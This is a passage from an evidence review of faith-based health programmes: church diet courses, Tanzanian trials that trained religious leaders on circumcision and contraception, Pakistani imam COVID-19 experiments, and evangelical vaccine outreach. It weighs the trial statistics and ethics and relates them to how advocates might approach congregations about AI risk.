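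*Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries* presents Resnicow's theory that surface changes make a programme acceptable but deep changes are needed for it to work. The evidence is mixed. *Cultural Adaptations of Healthcare Interventions* cites a synthesis of mental health programmes for young people in which surface changes alone did no better than the control groups. But *Effectiveness of Cultural Adaptations of Interventions Aimed at Smoking Cessation*, which also covers diet and exercise programmes for ethnic minorities, found no sign that depth mattered. Of the 13 studies with deep adaptations, four had significant effects. Three of the four programmes that drew on family values or involved relatives had significant effects, compared with none of the five that drew on religious values.

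Those tallies cover only a few studies, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. The categories are also loose, and *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts* found no method for telling surface changes from deep ones in the guidance it reviewed. Still, the Dallas course was a deliberate attempt at deep adaptation, and its effect on weight was at best modest.

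### Recruitment and legitimacy

The better case for religious content is that it may make a congregation more willing to accept the programme in the first place. Church leaders in Barbados, interviewed for *Faith-based leaders’ perceptions on the implementation of programs to promote healthy lifestyles*, thought health classes were appropriate but put spiritual health first. One worried about losing time for Bible study or prayer. The leaders expected biblical verses and examples to make churches more willing to adopt a programme. A class that treats health as a religious duty competes less with Bible study, because it can count as part of the church's own work.

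Church members also seem to like religious content. In *A Cardiovascular Health and Wellness Mobile Health Intervention Among Church-Going African Americans*, people who tested a heart-health app praised its use of scripture and the link it made between faith and health. These were volunteers speaking to the people who built the app, so their remarks are a poor guide to what would persuade people who didn't volunteer.

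Attendance is firmer evidence, but it is inconsistent. In San Antonio, people came to an average of 9.2 of the 14 faith-based sessions and 7.0 of the faith-placed ones. The Bible studies or the familiar teachers may have drawn people to the faith-based sessions, or the faith-placed group may have had little interest in first aid. FAITH also combined religious content with teachers from the congregation, and its attendance was only two percentage points higher than in the comparison churches. One Dallas church that was due to teach the standard course dropped out because it could not recruit enough women, but one church is weak evidence. Religious content made no difference when researchers in Pakistan telephoned imams about COVID-19 precautions.

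A direct test would offer some churches a religious version and others a secular one, then count how many in each group accepted. The Dallas trial could not do this because churches had to agree to take whichever version they were given before joining. Churches that would have refused a secular course may never have joined.

If legitimacy is the main benefit, who writes the religious material probably matters. In Dallas, a board of local pastors and pastors' wives developed it, with comments from the researchers. In San Antonio, the researchers wrote the Bible studies after consulting a pastor and a priest. An outside group that wrote its own sermon on AI risk and sent it to clergy would involve them even less, and would be using scripture to support a conclusion it had reached without them. That comes close to co-optation, and a congregation that noticed might trust the group less than if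 it had given a secular talk.

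## Tanzania: teaching religious leaders about circumcision and contraception

In northwest Tanzania, many Christians had a religious reason to refuse what health workers were offering. Religious teaching could therefore do more there than in the American diet and diabetes classes, where few churchgoers are likely to have had religious objections to losing weight.

Male circumcision lowers a heterosexual man's risk of catching HIV by about 60%. Around Mwanza, a city on Lake Victoria, more than 60% of Muslim men but fewer than 25% of Christian men were circumcised. To find out why, Downs, Fuunay and colleagues held ten discussion groups with 67 churchgoers in 2011, which they reported in *The body we leave behind* (2013). Many participants saw circumcision as a Muslim practice, and some thought it was for the promiscuous. All ten groups brought up the teaching that Christians need only a "circumcision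 of the heart". Some Christians also suspected that the government's circumcision programme was an attempt to convert them to Islam.

Only one of the 67 participants had ever heard circumcision discussed in church. Without guidance from their churches, people followed the custom of the Sukuma, the region's main ethnic group, who do not traditionally circumcise. But participants also knew arguments for it, such as that Jesus was circumcised. The researchers asked them about St Paul's statement that neither circumcision nor uncircumcision "counts for anything", which can be read as leaving Christians free to be circumcised for their health. Several participants proposed teaching the pastors first, so the idea for the programme came partly from the congregations.

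### A pastor and a clinician

*Educating religious leaders to promote uptake of male circumcision in Tanzania* (Downs, Mwakisole and colleagues, 2017) describes the one-day seminar that began the programme. A pastor and a clinician, both Tanzanian, taught it together in Kiswahili, the national language. The clinician worked for the health ministry's circumcision campaign and could answer questions about the operation, while the pastor could discuss whether a Christian should have it. They covered the medical evidence, the history of circumcision, scripture and tribal custom.

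In each village, the chairman of the Christian churches asked every church to send at least one man and one woman to a seminar. The seminars reached 1,194 leaders in eight villages, or about one for every 49 men and boys. The researchers then met the leaders every two weeks, individually and in groups, to answer questions and give feedback on their teaching. These meetings continued while the campaign was in the village, usually for three to six weeks.

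The leaders decided for themselves how to raise the subject with their congregations. The faith-based diabetes courses in Dallas and San Antonio, by contrast, came with scripture and lessons already chosen. The Tanzanian leaders' freedom makes co-optation less likely, although the researchers had chosen the subject and the behaviour they wanted to encourage.

### The circumcision trial

Downs and her colleagues tested the programme in 16 villages between June 2014 and December 2015. They paired villages that were within 60 kilometres of each other and due to receive the campaign at the same time, then tossed a coin to decide which village in each pair would get the seminar. The campaign offered free operations in all 16 villages and publicised them as usual through public meetings, drama, announcements and brochures.

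The campaign circumcised 52.8% of men and boys in the seminar villages (30,889 of 58,536) and 29.5% in the comparison villages (25,484 of 86,492). The median age of those circumcised was 15, and only about 7% were over 25, so parents probably had a say in many of the decisions.

| Seminar village | Circumcised | Comparison village | Circumcised | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
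| Nzera | 99.1% | Nyarugusu | 40.6% | +58.5 |
| Kharumwa | 66.6% | Nyang'wale | 33.8% | +32.8 |
| Mwamashimba | 38.6% | Ngudu | 7.4% | +31.2 |
| Misasi | 35.2% | Misungwi | 17.6% | +17.6 |
| Masumbwe | 54.7% | Uyovu | 37.3% | +17.4 |
| Chato | 49.7% | Kachwamba | 49.9% | −0.2 |
| Nyamilama | 25.2% | Nyambiti | 27.8% | −2.6 |
| Hungumalwa | 21.9% | Sumve | 35.4% | −13.5 |

The researchers' main result was an odds ratio of 3.2, though men in the seminar villages were only about 1.8 times as likely to have the operation (52.8% compared with 29.5%). The odds ratio is larger because it compares odds, which are the number of men who had the operation divided by the number who did not. The odds were 1.12 (52.8 to 47.2) in the seminar villages and 0.42 (29.5 to 70.5) in the others, which gives a raw odds ratio of about 2.7.

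The published figure is higher than 2.7 because the researchers' model compares each village with its partner. The raw calculation pools everyone, so large villages count for more. If each pair counts equally, the average odds ratio (a geometric mean) is 3.2. Nzera's pair raises that average considerably. In Nzera, 99.1% of men and boys were recorded as circumcised, which is odds of more than 100 to 1, and the pair's odds ratio was about 163. When the researchers left this pair out, their estimate fell to 1.8 (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.9).

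For all eight pairs, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.4 to 7.3. With 29.5% in the comparison villages as the baseline, an odds ratio of 1.4 would raise the share to about 37%, and one of 7.3 would raise it to about 75%. The interval is this wide because people in the same village behaved so much alike. After the correction for cluster trials, the 145,000 men and boys in the trial provide less information than about 100 unrelated people would.

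Even that interval is probably too narrow. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends correcting models of this kind when a trial has fewer than about 30 clusters, and the published interval appears to lack this correction. A simpler method, suited to very small trials, treats each pair as a single observation. It gives an average gain of 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 37. The trial still favours the seminar, but the evidence is weaker than the published P value of 0.006 suggests.

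The reasons men and boys gave clinic staff for coming make a real effect more likely. In the seminar villages, 30.8% said they had come because of something they heard in church, compared with 0.7% in the comparison villages. About 13,600 more people were circumcised in the seminar villages than would have been at the comparison villages' circumcision rate, and 9,527 people named the church as a reason. The church could therefore account for most of the difference, although some of the people who named it would have come anyway.

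The percentages themselves are less reliable because the researchers took each village's population from the 2012 census. Those totals included boys under ten, who were not eligible, and men who were already circumcised, about a fifth of men in the region, so the recorded shares are too low. Population growth after 2012, or visitors, would make them too high. Nzera's 99.1% can hardly be the true share of residents circumcised during the study, since many must have been too young or already circumcised. Random assignment makes such errors equally likely to favour either group, but with only eight villages in each, they may not balance. When the researchers removed 20% of the population from the comparison villages' totals, as if that many more men there had already been circumcised, the odds ratio was still 2.73.

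### The family planning trial

During the circumcision trial, women in the villages kept asking when the researchers would talk to them about family planning, according to Medical Xpress' *Working with community leaders found to boost family planning in Tanzania*. The team wrote a second seminar and tested it in 24 communities between 2018 and 2021, again with joint teaching, follow-up meetings and a coin toss. All the leaders in this trial were Christian.

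Couples again had a religious doubt, this time about contraception. *How gender and religion impact uptake of family planning* (Sundararajan, Yoder and colleagues, 2019) reports on 24 discussion groups with 206 Christians and Muslims. Some Christians cited God's command in Genesis to multiply and fill the earth. Others replied that having children you cannot look after is also a sin. Many Muslims were divided in the same way. The seminar could therefore build on an answer some believers had already reached. CCIH's free *Curriculum to Teach Christian Religious Leaders about Family Planning* (2024), which came out of the trial, covers both religious and medical aspects of contraception.

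The researchers counted the contraceptives that each community's public clinic dispensed in the year before the seminar and the year after. The number rose by 47% in the seminar communities and by 24% in the comparison communities. The main result is therefore a 19% increase relative to the comparison communities (1.47 divided by 1.24), with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 25%. This was far below the roughly threefold increase the researchers had predicted, according to the grant page of the John Templeton Foundation, which helped fund the trial.

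The interval looks too narrow here as well. It is about as wide as chance variation in individual clinic visits alone would produce, so it seems to leave out events that affect a whole community, such as the arrival of a new nurse. The seminar communities also dispensed fewer contraceptives at the start, typically 312 a year compared with 429, so they may have had more room to grow. They still dispensed fewer than the comparison communities afterwards (466 compared with 521).

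The smaller effect probably came mainly from people hearing the leaders' advice but not acting on it, rather than from leaders staying silent. CCIH's *Educating Religious Leaders about Family Planning* (2024), a set of slides by two of the researchers, reports that 40.8% of people who sought contraception in the seminar communities said a religious leader had advised them, compared with 0.5% in the comparison communities. The message reached at least as large a share of clinic users as in the circumcision trial.

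Using contraception usually takes more continued effort than circumcision. A man has the operation once, but a woman must keep using most contraceptives or return for more. Her husband may object, and many people in the discussion groups regarded him as the one who decides. Some women used contraception in secret. People also feared that contraceptives would cause cancer, infertility and birth defects, and some believed that a woman who does not use up all her eggs will fall ill. Even if a pastor answers a couple's religious objection, these other concerns may remain.

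The family planning trial also had less dependable supplies than the circumcision campaign, which brought a team of clinicians who could treat 100 to 200 people a day. The trial relied on ordinary clinics, where contraceptives were free but not always in stock. People most often chose injections and implants, but injections had been available for only half of the previous three months at the typical clinic in a seminar community.

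COVID-19 then cut contraceptive use by 28%. In the six seminar communities that completed most of their follow-up before the pandemic, the seminar's effect was 30%, and the researchers think the overall effect might have been nearly double without the pandemic. This is plausible but uncertain. The pandemic affected both groups, so it could shrink the difference between them only by making the seminar less effective, for example by keeping people who had heard the advice away from clinics. The estimate for the earlier communities also comes from half of a small trial.

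### A separate course for Muslims

The Christian course relied on the Bible, so the team could not simply give it to mosques. Chalem, Nzali and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 Muslim leaders and elders for *Perspectives of Muslim Religious Leaders to Shape an Educational Intervention*. All 32 said that Islam encourages parents to space births, but they disagreed about modern contraceptives. Some objected that Islam forbids substances that harm the body. Everyone interviewed wanted Muslim leaders to do the teaching, and only five also suggested medical professionals.

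*Evaluation of a pilot family planning educational seminar* (Cordeiro, Gumanneh and colleagues, 2025) reports the first test of a Muslim version, taught by two senior Muslim leaders and a doctor. Six weeks later, the 48 leaders and elders who attended rated it above 4.5 out of 5 on average on every question. Some still wanted a fuller explanation of side effects, and so a few remained unsure whether Islam permits modern contraception. The pilot had no comparison group and did not count contraceptives, so it provides evidence that attendees found the seminar acceptable but does not show that it changed behaviour.

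### What made the message easier to act on

The Tanzanian seminars addressed a specific religious doubt at a time when people could act on the answer. A man who heard on Sunday that circumcision was compatible with his faith could have the operation free that week at a health centre in his village. Leaders also knew exactly what they were encouraging, and researchers could count how many people did it.

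An earlier programme for adolescents in Mwanza suggests that information and a nearby service may not be enough. According to Downs and colleagues, it combined sex education in schools with condoms and youth-friendly clinics. It increased knowledge but had no effect on sexual behaviour, HIV infection or pregnancy. Evaluators attributed this to focusing too much on what individuals know and too little on the social pressures on them. Religious leaders may be better placed to change what a community finds acceptable, but the two programmes differed in too many ways for this comparison to show whether they are.

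A trial in Nigerian churches combined similar advantages. Churches held baby showers where pregnant women received health teaching and could take an HIV test on the spot, and 92% of the women took a test, compared with 55% in other churches. *Effectiveness of engaging religious leaders in maternal health education* reports that pregnant women in rural Ethiopia made more use of health services after researchers trained religious leaders there. Like the FAITH blood-pressure trial, all of these studies tested whole packages, so they cannot show how much each part contributed.

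The approach may also fail where leaders' objections are stronger. *Christians' cut* (Golomski and Nyawo, 2017) found that Christians in Swaziland (now Eswatini) considered the circumcision campaign's messages offensive, and many rejected the operation. A commentary on the first Tanzanian trial, reprinted in Medical Brief's *Benefits of educating religious leaders on medical male circumcision*, raises the question of whether teaching leaders would work for practices they oppose on religious grounds, such as condom use in commercial sex. In Mwanza most churches had said nothing about circumcision, so their leaders could support it without reversing a teaching.

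For AI risk, the closest match would be a session held while a regulator is taking public comments, with forms and help available in the same building. Organisers would first have to find out whether members have religious doubts about commenting. A theological answer will not help much if members are uninterested or do not believe a comment would matter.

### Foreign money and the power of local leaders

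The circumcision trial had American funders, including the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation and the US government's National Institutes of Health. Downs and colleagues say that the funders had no role in the design or analysis, and do not report that leaders objected to the source of the money. But foreign involvement did cause suspicion in one village, apparently Nzera, where an influential church leader preached that foreign devil worshippers were running the campaign and stealing foreskins for profit.

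The campaign invited him to the health centre, where he watched the staff work and burn the foreskins. He changed his mind and preached repeatedly in favour of circumcision. Downs and colleagues think the public argument, which also drew in the village's civic leaders, may have helped produce the exceptional result there. They also think it would be hard to repeat. This is only one case, and similar suspicion did far more damage to polio vaccination in northern Nigeria.

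In September 2018, two months after the family planning trial began, President John Magufuli told a rally that advice on birth control came from "foreigners with sinister motives", according to the campaign group Population Matters (2018). *Tanzania suspends U.S.-funded family planning ads on radio, television* (Dausen, 2018) reports that later that month the health ministry ordered an American-funded project to stop its broadcasts. The trial's seminars went ahead. Tanzanian teachers and local clergy may have made them look less foreign than an advertising campaign, but the trial did not test this. It is also unclear how much the religious leaders knew about who was paying. If a programme is trusted because people don't know who funds it, it could lose that trust when they find out.

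A commentary republished by IPPF (2023), an international family planning federation, raises a different concern, that training gives religious leaders more power as well as more knowledge, and some could use that power to pressure women. The researchers replied in their slides that nobody they interviewed had described coercion, and that leaders sent women to clinics for further information and the final decision. That is reassuring, but a woman who felt pressured by her pastor might not tell researchers who had worked with him. A rise in contraceptive use also can't show whether women chose freely or gave in to pressure.

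## Pakistan: imams and COVID-19 precautions

The Tanzanian researchers counted how many people came to a clinic, the last step in a long process. Two trials in Pakistan in 2020 examined separate steps in a similar process. In one, researchers tested whether a telephone call could get imams to tell worshippers to wear masks. In the other, they tested whether villagers behaved differently after imams made announcements about COVID-19. Both teams also asked people what they knew about the disease, which gives some evidence on whether behaviour changed because people learned something.

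The government had suspended congregational prayer in March 2020, but influential clerics opposed the order and police clashed with worshippers outside some mosques. The government and clerics then negotiated an agreement that mosques could stay open if they followed 20 rules. Worshippers had to wear masks, stand six feet apart and do their ritual washing at home. Mosques had to remove their shared prayer mats and keep out children and people over 50. Officials hardly enforced the rules, and NGOs reported in May that 80% of mosques were ignoring them.

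### A call to the imam, then a call from a stranger

*Religious Leaders' Compliance with State Authority* (Vyborny, 2024) describes the trial with imams in Punjab in the three weeks before the festival of Eid ul Azha in July 2020. Vyborny's team found the imams through a government list of people licensed to register marriages, and randomly assigned them to different versions of a phone call. Every caller said he worked for a research centre, not the government, then asked what the imam knew about COVID-19 and what his mosque was doing about it. Calls to the comparison group ended after these questions.

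The caller then tried to persuade the other imams to follow the rules. He stressed that the imam was an important leader who could protect vulnerable members of the congregation. He went through the main rules and asked for the imam's reactions. He also asked the imam to commit to following the rules and to publicize them in sermons and over the mosque loudspeaker. Some of these imams also heard religious arguments, including sayings of the Prophet about plague, rulings by Sunni and Shia authorities abroad, and the endorsement of the rules by Pakistan's top religious leaders.

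Vyborny used mystery shoppers, people who pose as ordinary customers to observe behavior without revealing that they are doing research, because many imams would probably have said they required masks to please a researcher who asked. A few days before the festival, a different caller rang each imam and said that he and his father wanted to check the time of prayers. He asked how he should prepare and said he would prefer not to wear a mask. The caller did not know which kind of call the imam had received earlier. About 10% of imams seemed suspicious, with no difference between the groups, and several later rang back to confirm the time of prayers.

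In the comparison group, 36% of imams told the caller that he had to wear a mask. The share was about ten percentage points higher among imams who had heard the persuasive script (95% confidence interval about 2 to 18 points, 609 imams in the analysis). These imams were also more likely to recommend washing at home. Hardly any imam in either group asked the father's age or suggested that he stay away. Vyborny points out that a man can wear a mask and still fulfil his duty to pray with others, whereas the age rule would have stopped him from doing so. The caller also sounded young, so some imams may not have pictured an elderly father.

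The calls cost about 75 cents per imam. Vyborny estimates that reaching all of Pakistan's roughly 200,000 community mosques would cost about $150,000, similar to the cost of a three-week television or radio campaign. However, the trial covers only the first steps between giving imams a message and changing what worshippers do. Nobody counted masks at the prayers, and an imam who tells a stranger on the telephone that masks are compulsory may still admit a man without one.

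### Religious arguments made no difference

The secular script raised the share of imams who required masks by 12 percentage points, and the script with religious arguments raised it by 7. The difference could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the effect of adding religious arguments could be anywhere from a loss of about 15 points to a gain of about 5. The Dallas diabetes trial was too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit from religious content, but the Pakistan result makes a large benefit unlikely.

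It may be weak evidence about congregations, though, because imams already know the sayings of the Prophet and are unlikely to learn anything new from a lay researcher who quotes them. Ordinary believers may respond differently. *The Religious Roots of Belief in Misinformation* reports an Indian experiment in which corrections with a religious framing reduced belief in false stories, sometimes more than standard corrections did. A trial registered as *From the Pulpit to the People* is more relevant to sermons. It was designed to randomly assign state-run mosques in Punjab to fully religious or partly secular sermons on the rights of neighbours and women between February and July 2025.

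### Why new knowledge is an unlikely explanation

Before the persuasive part of the call, the researchers asked each imam whether people without symptoms can spread COVID-19 and whether it can spread through coughs without physical contact. About 69% answered both questions correctly. An imam who knows both facts has a reason to ask worshippers who seem healthy to wear masks.

Among imams who had answered both questions correctly, the call raised the share requiring masks by about 16 points. Among the rest, the estimate was a 4-point fall, which was not distinguishable from no change. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, although its confidence interval is wide. This is the opposite of the pattern expected if the call worked by teaching imams how the disease spreads, because the effect should then have been largest among those who did not know.

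Vyborny concludes that the conversation worked through persuasion or commitment. The imams who responded already knew why masks mattered, and the caller connected that knowledge to their duty as leaders. The caller also got them to say that they would act, and people often try to keep such commitments. The trial cannot show which mattered more, because every persuasive script contained both.

Two other explanations are less likely. Imams who knew how COVID-19 spreads tended to be better educated, but the pattern remained when Vyborny adjusted for education. The call might have taught imams the rules rather than the science, but 97% of those who heard the script said they already knew of the 20-point plan. That figure is probably inflated, since few people like to admit they don't know a rule that applies to them.

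The call might also have worked as a reminder. To test this, the researchers sent mystery shoppers to 631 imams they had never surveyed, and found that the survey alone made no detectable difference to what imams said. This rules out the possibility that the call worked just by reminding imams that COVID-19 exists, but it might still have worked by reminding them of the rules, which only the persuasive script covered.

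Knowledge alone had apparently not led imams to act, but persuasion may not work without it. In the comparison group, imams who understood how COVID-19 spreads were no more likely to require masks than those who did not (36% and 40%). The call, however, had no visible effect on imams who lacked this knowledge. If the same is true of AI risk, a call urging clergy to speak about it would mostly persuade those who already see why AI might be dangerous, and the others would need teaching first.

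### Announcements from the mosque

In the second trial, reported in *The Power of Faith*, Avdeenko, Gärtner and colleagues (2025) followed people in almost 900 villages in Punjab and Sindh, working with the National Rural Support Programme, a Pakistani charity. They randomly assigned each village to one of three groups. In the first, people received no information from the project. In the second, the charity's staff telephoned people for 15 to 20 minutes about symptoms, transmission, hygiene, distancing and masks. In the third, people were due to receive the same call, and local activists also persuaded imams to broadcast a short version over mosque loudspeakers.

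Imams made an average of 147 announcements per village over about three weeks. They told people to wash their hands, avoid large gatherings and keep two metres apart. The printed script contains no religious argument and does not mention masks or work. It tells people to stay at home only if they suspect that they or someone in their household is infected.

The researchers interviewed people before the campaign and again about two months after the calls, and analysed the 6,483 who answered the main questions both times. In villages with announcements, the share who had worked outside the home in the past week was 3.6 percentage points lower than the 48.6% in villages with no information. (The paper's introduction gives 4.2 points, but its detailed results give 3.6.) Among men, the share fell by 4.8 points from 60%, and they worked almost half a day less per week. Men also reported slightly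 less social contact, though the evidence is weaker. The call alone had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes.

Neither version of the campaign changed mask use or handwashing. The government and other organisations were already promoting these habits, and mask use rose by about 20 points in all three groups during the study. People may have been more open to advice they had not heard so often, or the project may have come too late to add anything.

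Competing campaigns also affect how to interpret the failure of the telephone call. In the control villages, 86% of people said they had received a call about COVID-19 from someone. The researchers were therefore testing the effect of one more call, and the lack of effect does not show that secular information never works.

### Did men act without learning?

Avdeenko and colleagues report that men changed their behaviour without a significant gain in knowledge, while women gained knowledge but did not change their behaviour. The figures are only weak evidence for this separation between knowledge and behaviour. The table shows the effects of the call plus announcements in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

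| Outcome | Men, estimate | Men, 95% interval | Women, estimate | Women, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less work outside the home | 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| More knowledge of COVID-19 | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.11 |

Men and women gained almost the same amount of knowledge. The women's gain is just significant at the lenient 10% level, and the men's just misses it. The effect on work differed more between men and women, but chance could explain that difference too. Women also had less room to cut back, since only 26% had worked outside the home at the start, compared with 50% of men.

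The evidence that men's behaviour did not depend on factual knowledge is somewhat better than the comparison with women. The knowledge score covers symptoms, ways of catching the virus and ways of preventing it, and a gain of 0.04 is probably too small to have caused the change in work. Men in the villages with announcements were also 4.3 points more likely to worry about infecting their families. Avdeenko and colleagues think this concern for others motivated the men. The same concern was central to the script that persuaded Vyborny's imams, though neither trial isolated its effect.

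Women in these villages came to expect catching COVID-19 to cost them less, including in medical bills and lost income, which may have given them less reason to be careful. The researchers had no figures for the true cost, so they could not tell whether the women had become better informed or too relaxed.

### The imam or the repetition?

People in the third group heard from a different person, but they could also hear announcements several times a week, while people in the second group received a single call. Repetition might therefore explain what appears to be a messenger effect, the difference made by who delivers a message when its content stays the same.

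Avdeenko and colleagues offer three replies. The first is that villages with more announcements did not show consistently larger effects. This would be stronger evidence if the researchers had randomly assigned the number of announcements, but it depended on how well activists got on with the local imams. Even the village with the fewest announcements had 12, and reminders beyond that may have no added effect.

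They also found that the fall in work was concentrated among men who went to the mosque at least four days a week, which is what we would expect if trust in imams mattered. But the difference between these men and less frequent worshippers is not statistically significant, and social contact fell only among the less frequent worshippers. The researchers suggest that devout men were unwilling to give up religious gatherings and cut back on work instead. That is possible, but the theory that trust in imams mattered could then explain a fall in social contact in either group, so these results give it little support.

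Finally, the researchers infer from what people remembered that the main difference between the groups was who had spoken, not whether the message came by telephone or loudspeaker. In the villages with imams' announcements, 48% recalled hearing a loudspeaker message about COVID-19, compared with 46% in the villages with only the telephone call. Among those who recalled one, 88% in the first group and 83% in the second said it came from a mosque.

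These figures are a problem for both explanations, the imam and the repetition. Together they imply that 43% of people in one group and 38% in the other remembered a mosque announcement. A 5-point difference in exposure could hardly have reduced the share of people working by 3.6 points, unless most of the additional people who heard an announcement stopped work. More likely, many people had forgotten the announcements after two months, in which case their memories are poor evidence about who spoke or how often.

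The announcements might also have reduced men's work by discouraging employers from hiring. Daily-wage labourers accounted for most of the fall, and a farmer or builder who heard the loudspeaker might have hired fewer of them. Wages did not clearly rise or fall, so the wage data do not show whether workers stayed at home or employers hired less.

Avdeenko and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a reminder effect. The difference between the two campaigns is also less certain than the headline result, with a P value of 0.077 for the overall measure of work, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A better test would broadcast the same words equally often over the same loudspeakers, with an imam reading them in half the villages and a charity worker in the rest.

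### One greeting changed in India

An experiment in India avoided the problem of repetition by changing only a greeting. Armand, Augsburg and colleagues (2024), in *Religious proximity and misinformation*, sent two recorded telephone messages to residents of slums in Lucknow and Kanpur, cities with a history of tension between Hindus and Muslims. A local citizen introduced each message with either "namaste", which suggested he was Hindu, or "salam alaykum", which suggested he was Muslim. Doctors who did not reveal their religion then recommended precautions and corrected false beliefs. A comparison group heard Bollywood gossip after the same greetings.

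The doctors' messages improved people's reported precautions by 0.06 standard deviations, according to the earlier version of the paper, *Social proximity and misinformation* (2023). Recipients whose greeting matched their own religion scored 0.09 standard deviations higher than other recipients. If equal numbers received each greeting, these figures imply that messages with the other religion's greeting had almost no effect.

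People who answered the phone also listened to more of the message when the greeting matched their religion (45% rather than 40%, or about seven extra seconds). The matching greeting did not change how much of the Bollywood gossip people heard, so it seems to have mattered only when the content was useful.

Of the three experiments, this one best isolates the effect of the messenger, because the advice was identical. The precautions were self-reported, but people who cared most about giving acceptable answers did not show a larger effect. The experiment also had no neutral greeting, so the researchers could not tell whether a shared religion attracted people or a different one put them off. The speaker was an unknown citizen, so the experiment tested shared identity, not the authority of clergy.

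Here too, a matching greeting improved the precautions people reported taking without changing how effective they thought masks, handwashing and distancing were. But it made them less inclined to agree with false claims about COVID-19 when the researchers attributed those claims to someone of their own religion.

### The ethics of changing behaviour without understanding

Men in the Pakistani villages with announcements lost about 199 rupees a week, or 11.5% of their income. That was only about $1.20, but most were poor, and the labourers who cut back most lived from one day's wage to the next. The imams had not asked healthy people to stop work. Too few people reported illness for the researchers to tell whether the campaign prevented infections. If employers caused some of the fall in income, some of the men had not chosen it.

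Such campaigns have a reasonable defence. It is sensible to follow a reliable doctor's advice about antibiotics without knowing how the drugs work. During an epidemic, waiting until everyone understands the science would also expose other people to harm. And a person who scores low on a knowledge test may still have a good reason to act, such as knowing that he might infect his mother, even if he cannot list another symptom.

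However, an imam's standing is not evidence about a virus. Avdeenko and colleagues suggest that his authority may have created social pressure to comply, which is different from giving people a reason to comply. People who act mainly on trust or pressure are also easily led to make bad choices. In Pakistan, Taliban propaganda that exploited the CIA's sham vaccination campaign lowered vaccination rates.

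Trusted messages may also make people less careful about what they believe. In the Indian experiment, people sent a doctor's message were 2.3 percentage points less likely to say they often checked whether information was true. The researchers think these people felt more confident about dismissing false claims. Checking less does little harm while the trusted source is right, but it could leave people less prepared for a source that is wrong.

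Vyborny's persuasive call is easier to justify than an announcement that works through deference. The caller said who he was, and the imams who responded already understood the reason for masks and could have refused. Her mystery shoppers raise a separate problem because they lied. The 631 imams whom the researchers had not surveyed had no earlier call in which to consent. The deception took only a few minutes and drew more honest answers than a survey would have, and Duke University's ethics board approved the study. But a group trying to build trust with congregations would put that trust at serious risk if members found out it had sent people posing as worshippers.

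The case for relying on deference to imams is weaker for AI risk than it was for COVID-19. Health authorities broadly agreed on distancing and handwashing, but specialists do not broadly agree about AI, so an imam who told his congregation what to think would be deciding a question that experts still dispute. If members then wrote to a regulator out of loyalty to him, organisers could count the letters as participation, but the regulator would learn little about the members' own views. Organisers would therefore need to test understanding separately, even when many people take part.

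## American evangelicals and the COVID-19 vaccine

Francis Collins, the US official who did most to promote COVID-19 vaccination among evangelicals, was an evangelical himself, whereas the callers in the Pakistani trials were strangers to the imams they were trying to persuade. Collins directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, and often spoke about his faith. Evangelicals are Protestants who stress personal conversion and the authority of the Bible, and a strong majority of them lean Republican.

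White evangelicals were more hesitant about the vaccine than most Americans, but the gap was smaller than public debate might suggest. By late August 2021, about two-thirds of them had received at least one dose, compared with almost three-quarters of all adults, according to polling cited by The Roys Report, a Christian news site.

### Collins and the pastors

Collins had founded BioLogos, an organisation that argues science and Christianity are compatible, which gave him an audience early in the pandemic. In April 2020 BioLogos and the magazine Christianity Today held a livestream in which he answered doubts about the natural origin of the virus, as Christianity Today's *To Debunk Viral Conspiracies, First Build Trust* (2020) reports. That August BioLogos published a statement urging Christians to heed public health experts and take a vaccine when one was ready. The statement eventually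 drew more than 8,000 signatures, up from the 2,700 reported in The Christian Post's *2,700 evangelicals warn against politicizing coronavirus, urge Christians to take vaccine*.

Once vaccines were available, Collins appeared with well-known pastors and writers, including Rick Warren, Tim Keller and the theologian N. T. Wright. Religion News Service's *Francis Collins urges evangelicals* (2021) describes his April 2021 webinar with Russell Moore, then the Southern Baptists' chief ethicist, and the president of Christianity Today. Collins told the roughly 480 viewers that this was "a love-your-neighbor moment". He explained why to Christianity Today (2021) two months later, saying that young children could not yet have the vaccine and that it might not work in people having chemotherapy, so both groups depended on others to stop the virus spreading. At the webinar, Moore addressed a religious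 objection by telling viewers that taking the vaccine would not involve them in abortion.

Collins also asked pastors to pass the message on. On a September 2021 podcast with Ed Stetzer, a dean at the evangelical Wheaton College, he urged them to "use your credibility with your flock". The government also recruited religious leaders directly. The Surgeon General announced that Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, had agreed to join its vaccination campaign.

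This outreach relied on a scientist who shared his listeners' faith and on clergy who repeated medical advice. Researchers tested versions of both approaches in 2021, but none evaluated Collins's campaign itself.

### What hesitant evangelicals said would persuade them

In a 2021 survey by the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), 47% of white evangelicals who were hesitant about the vaccine said encouragement or practical help from their religious community would make them more likely to get it. Figures like this made outreach through churches look promising, though people are not always good at predicting what will change their minds, and someone who became "more likely" to get vaccinated might still refuse.

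In *Between Healthcare Practitioners and Clergy*, Guidry, Miller and colleagues (2022) asked 531 vaccinated and unvaccinated evangelicals similar questions about whether they would be more likely to get the vaccine if, for example, a religious leader they trusted recommended it or a nearby congregation offered it. The average answer was 3.4 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant it would make no difference.

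PRRI repeated its survey in June 2021, and Marshall (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy*, took the results as evidence that religious groups had helped to raise vaccination. They may have, but vaccination was rising among most Americans that spring, and a survey cannot show how many people would have been vaccinated anyway. Experiments can separate the effect of a messenger from that general rise.

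### A Christian scientist

*Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021) describes an experiment run in May and June 2021 with 1,765 unvaccinated American Christians who were at least moderately religious. Everyone read a biography of Francis Collins, watched a video of him answering questions about the vaccines, and read a short essay about medical experts' endorsement of the vaccines. For a randomly chosen group, the biography also identified Collins as a Christian, he began the video by declaring his trust in Jesus, and the essay added that many medical experts are religious.

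| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Effect of adding the religious material | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
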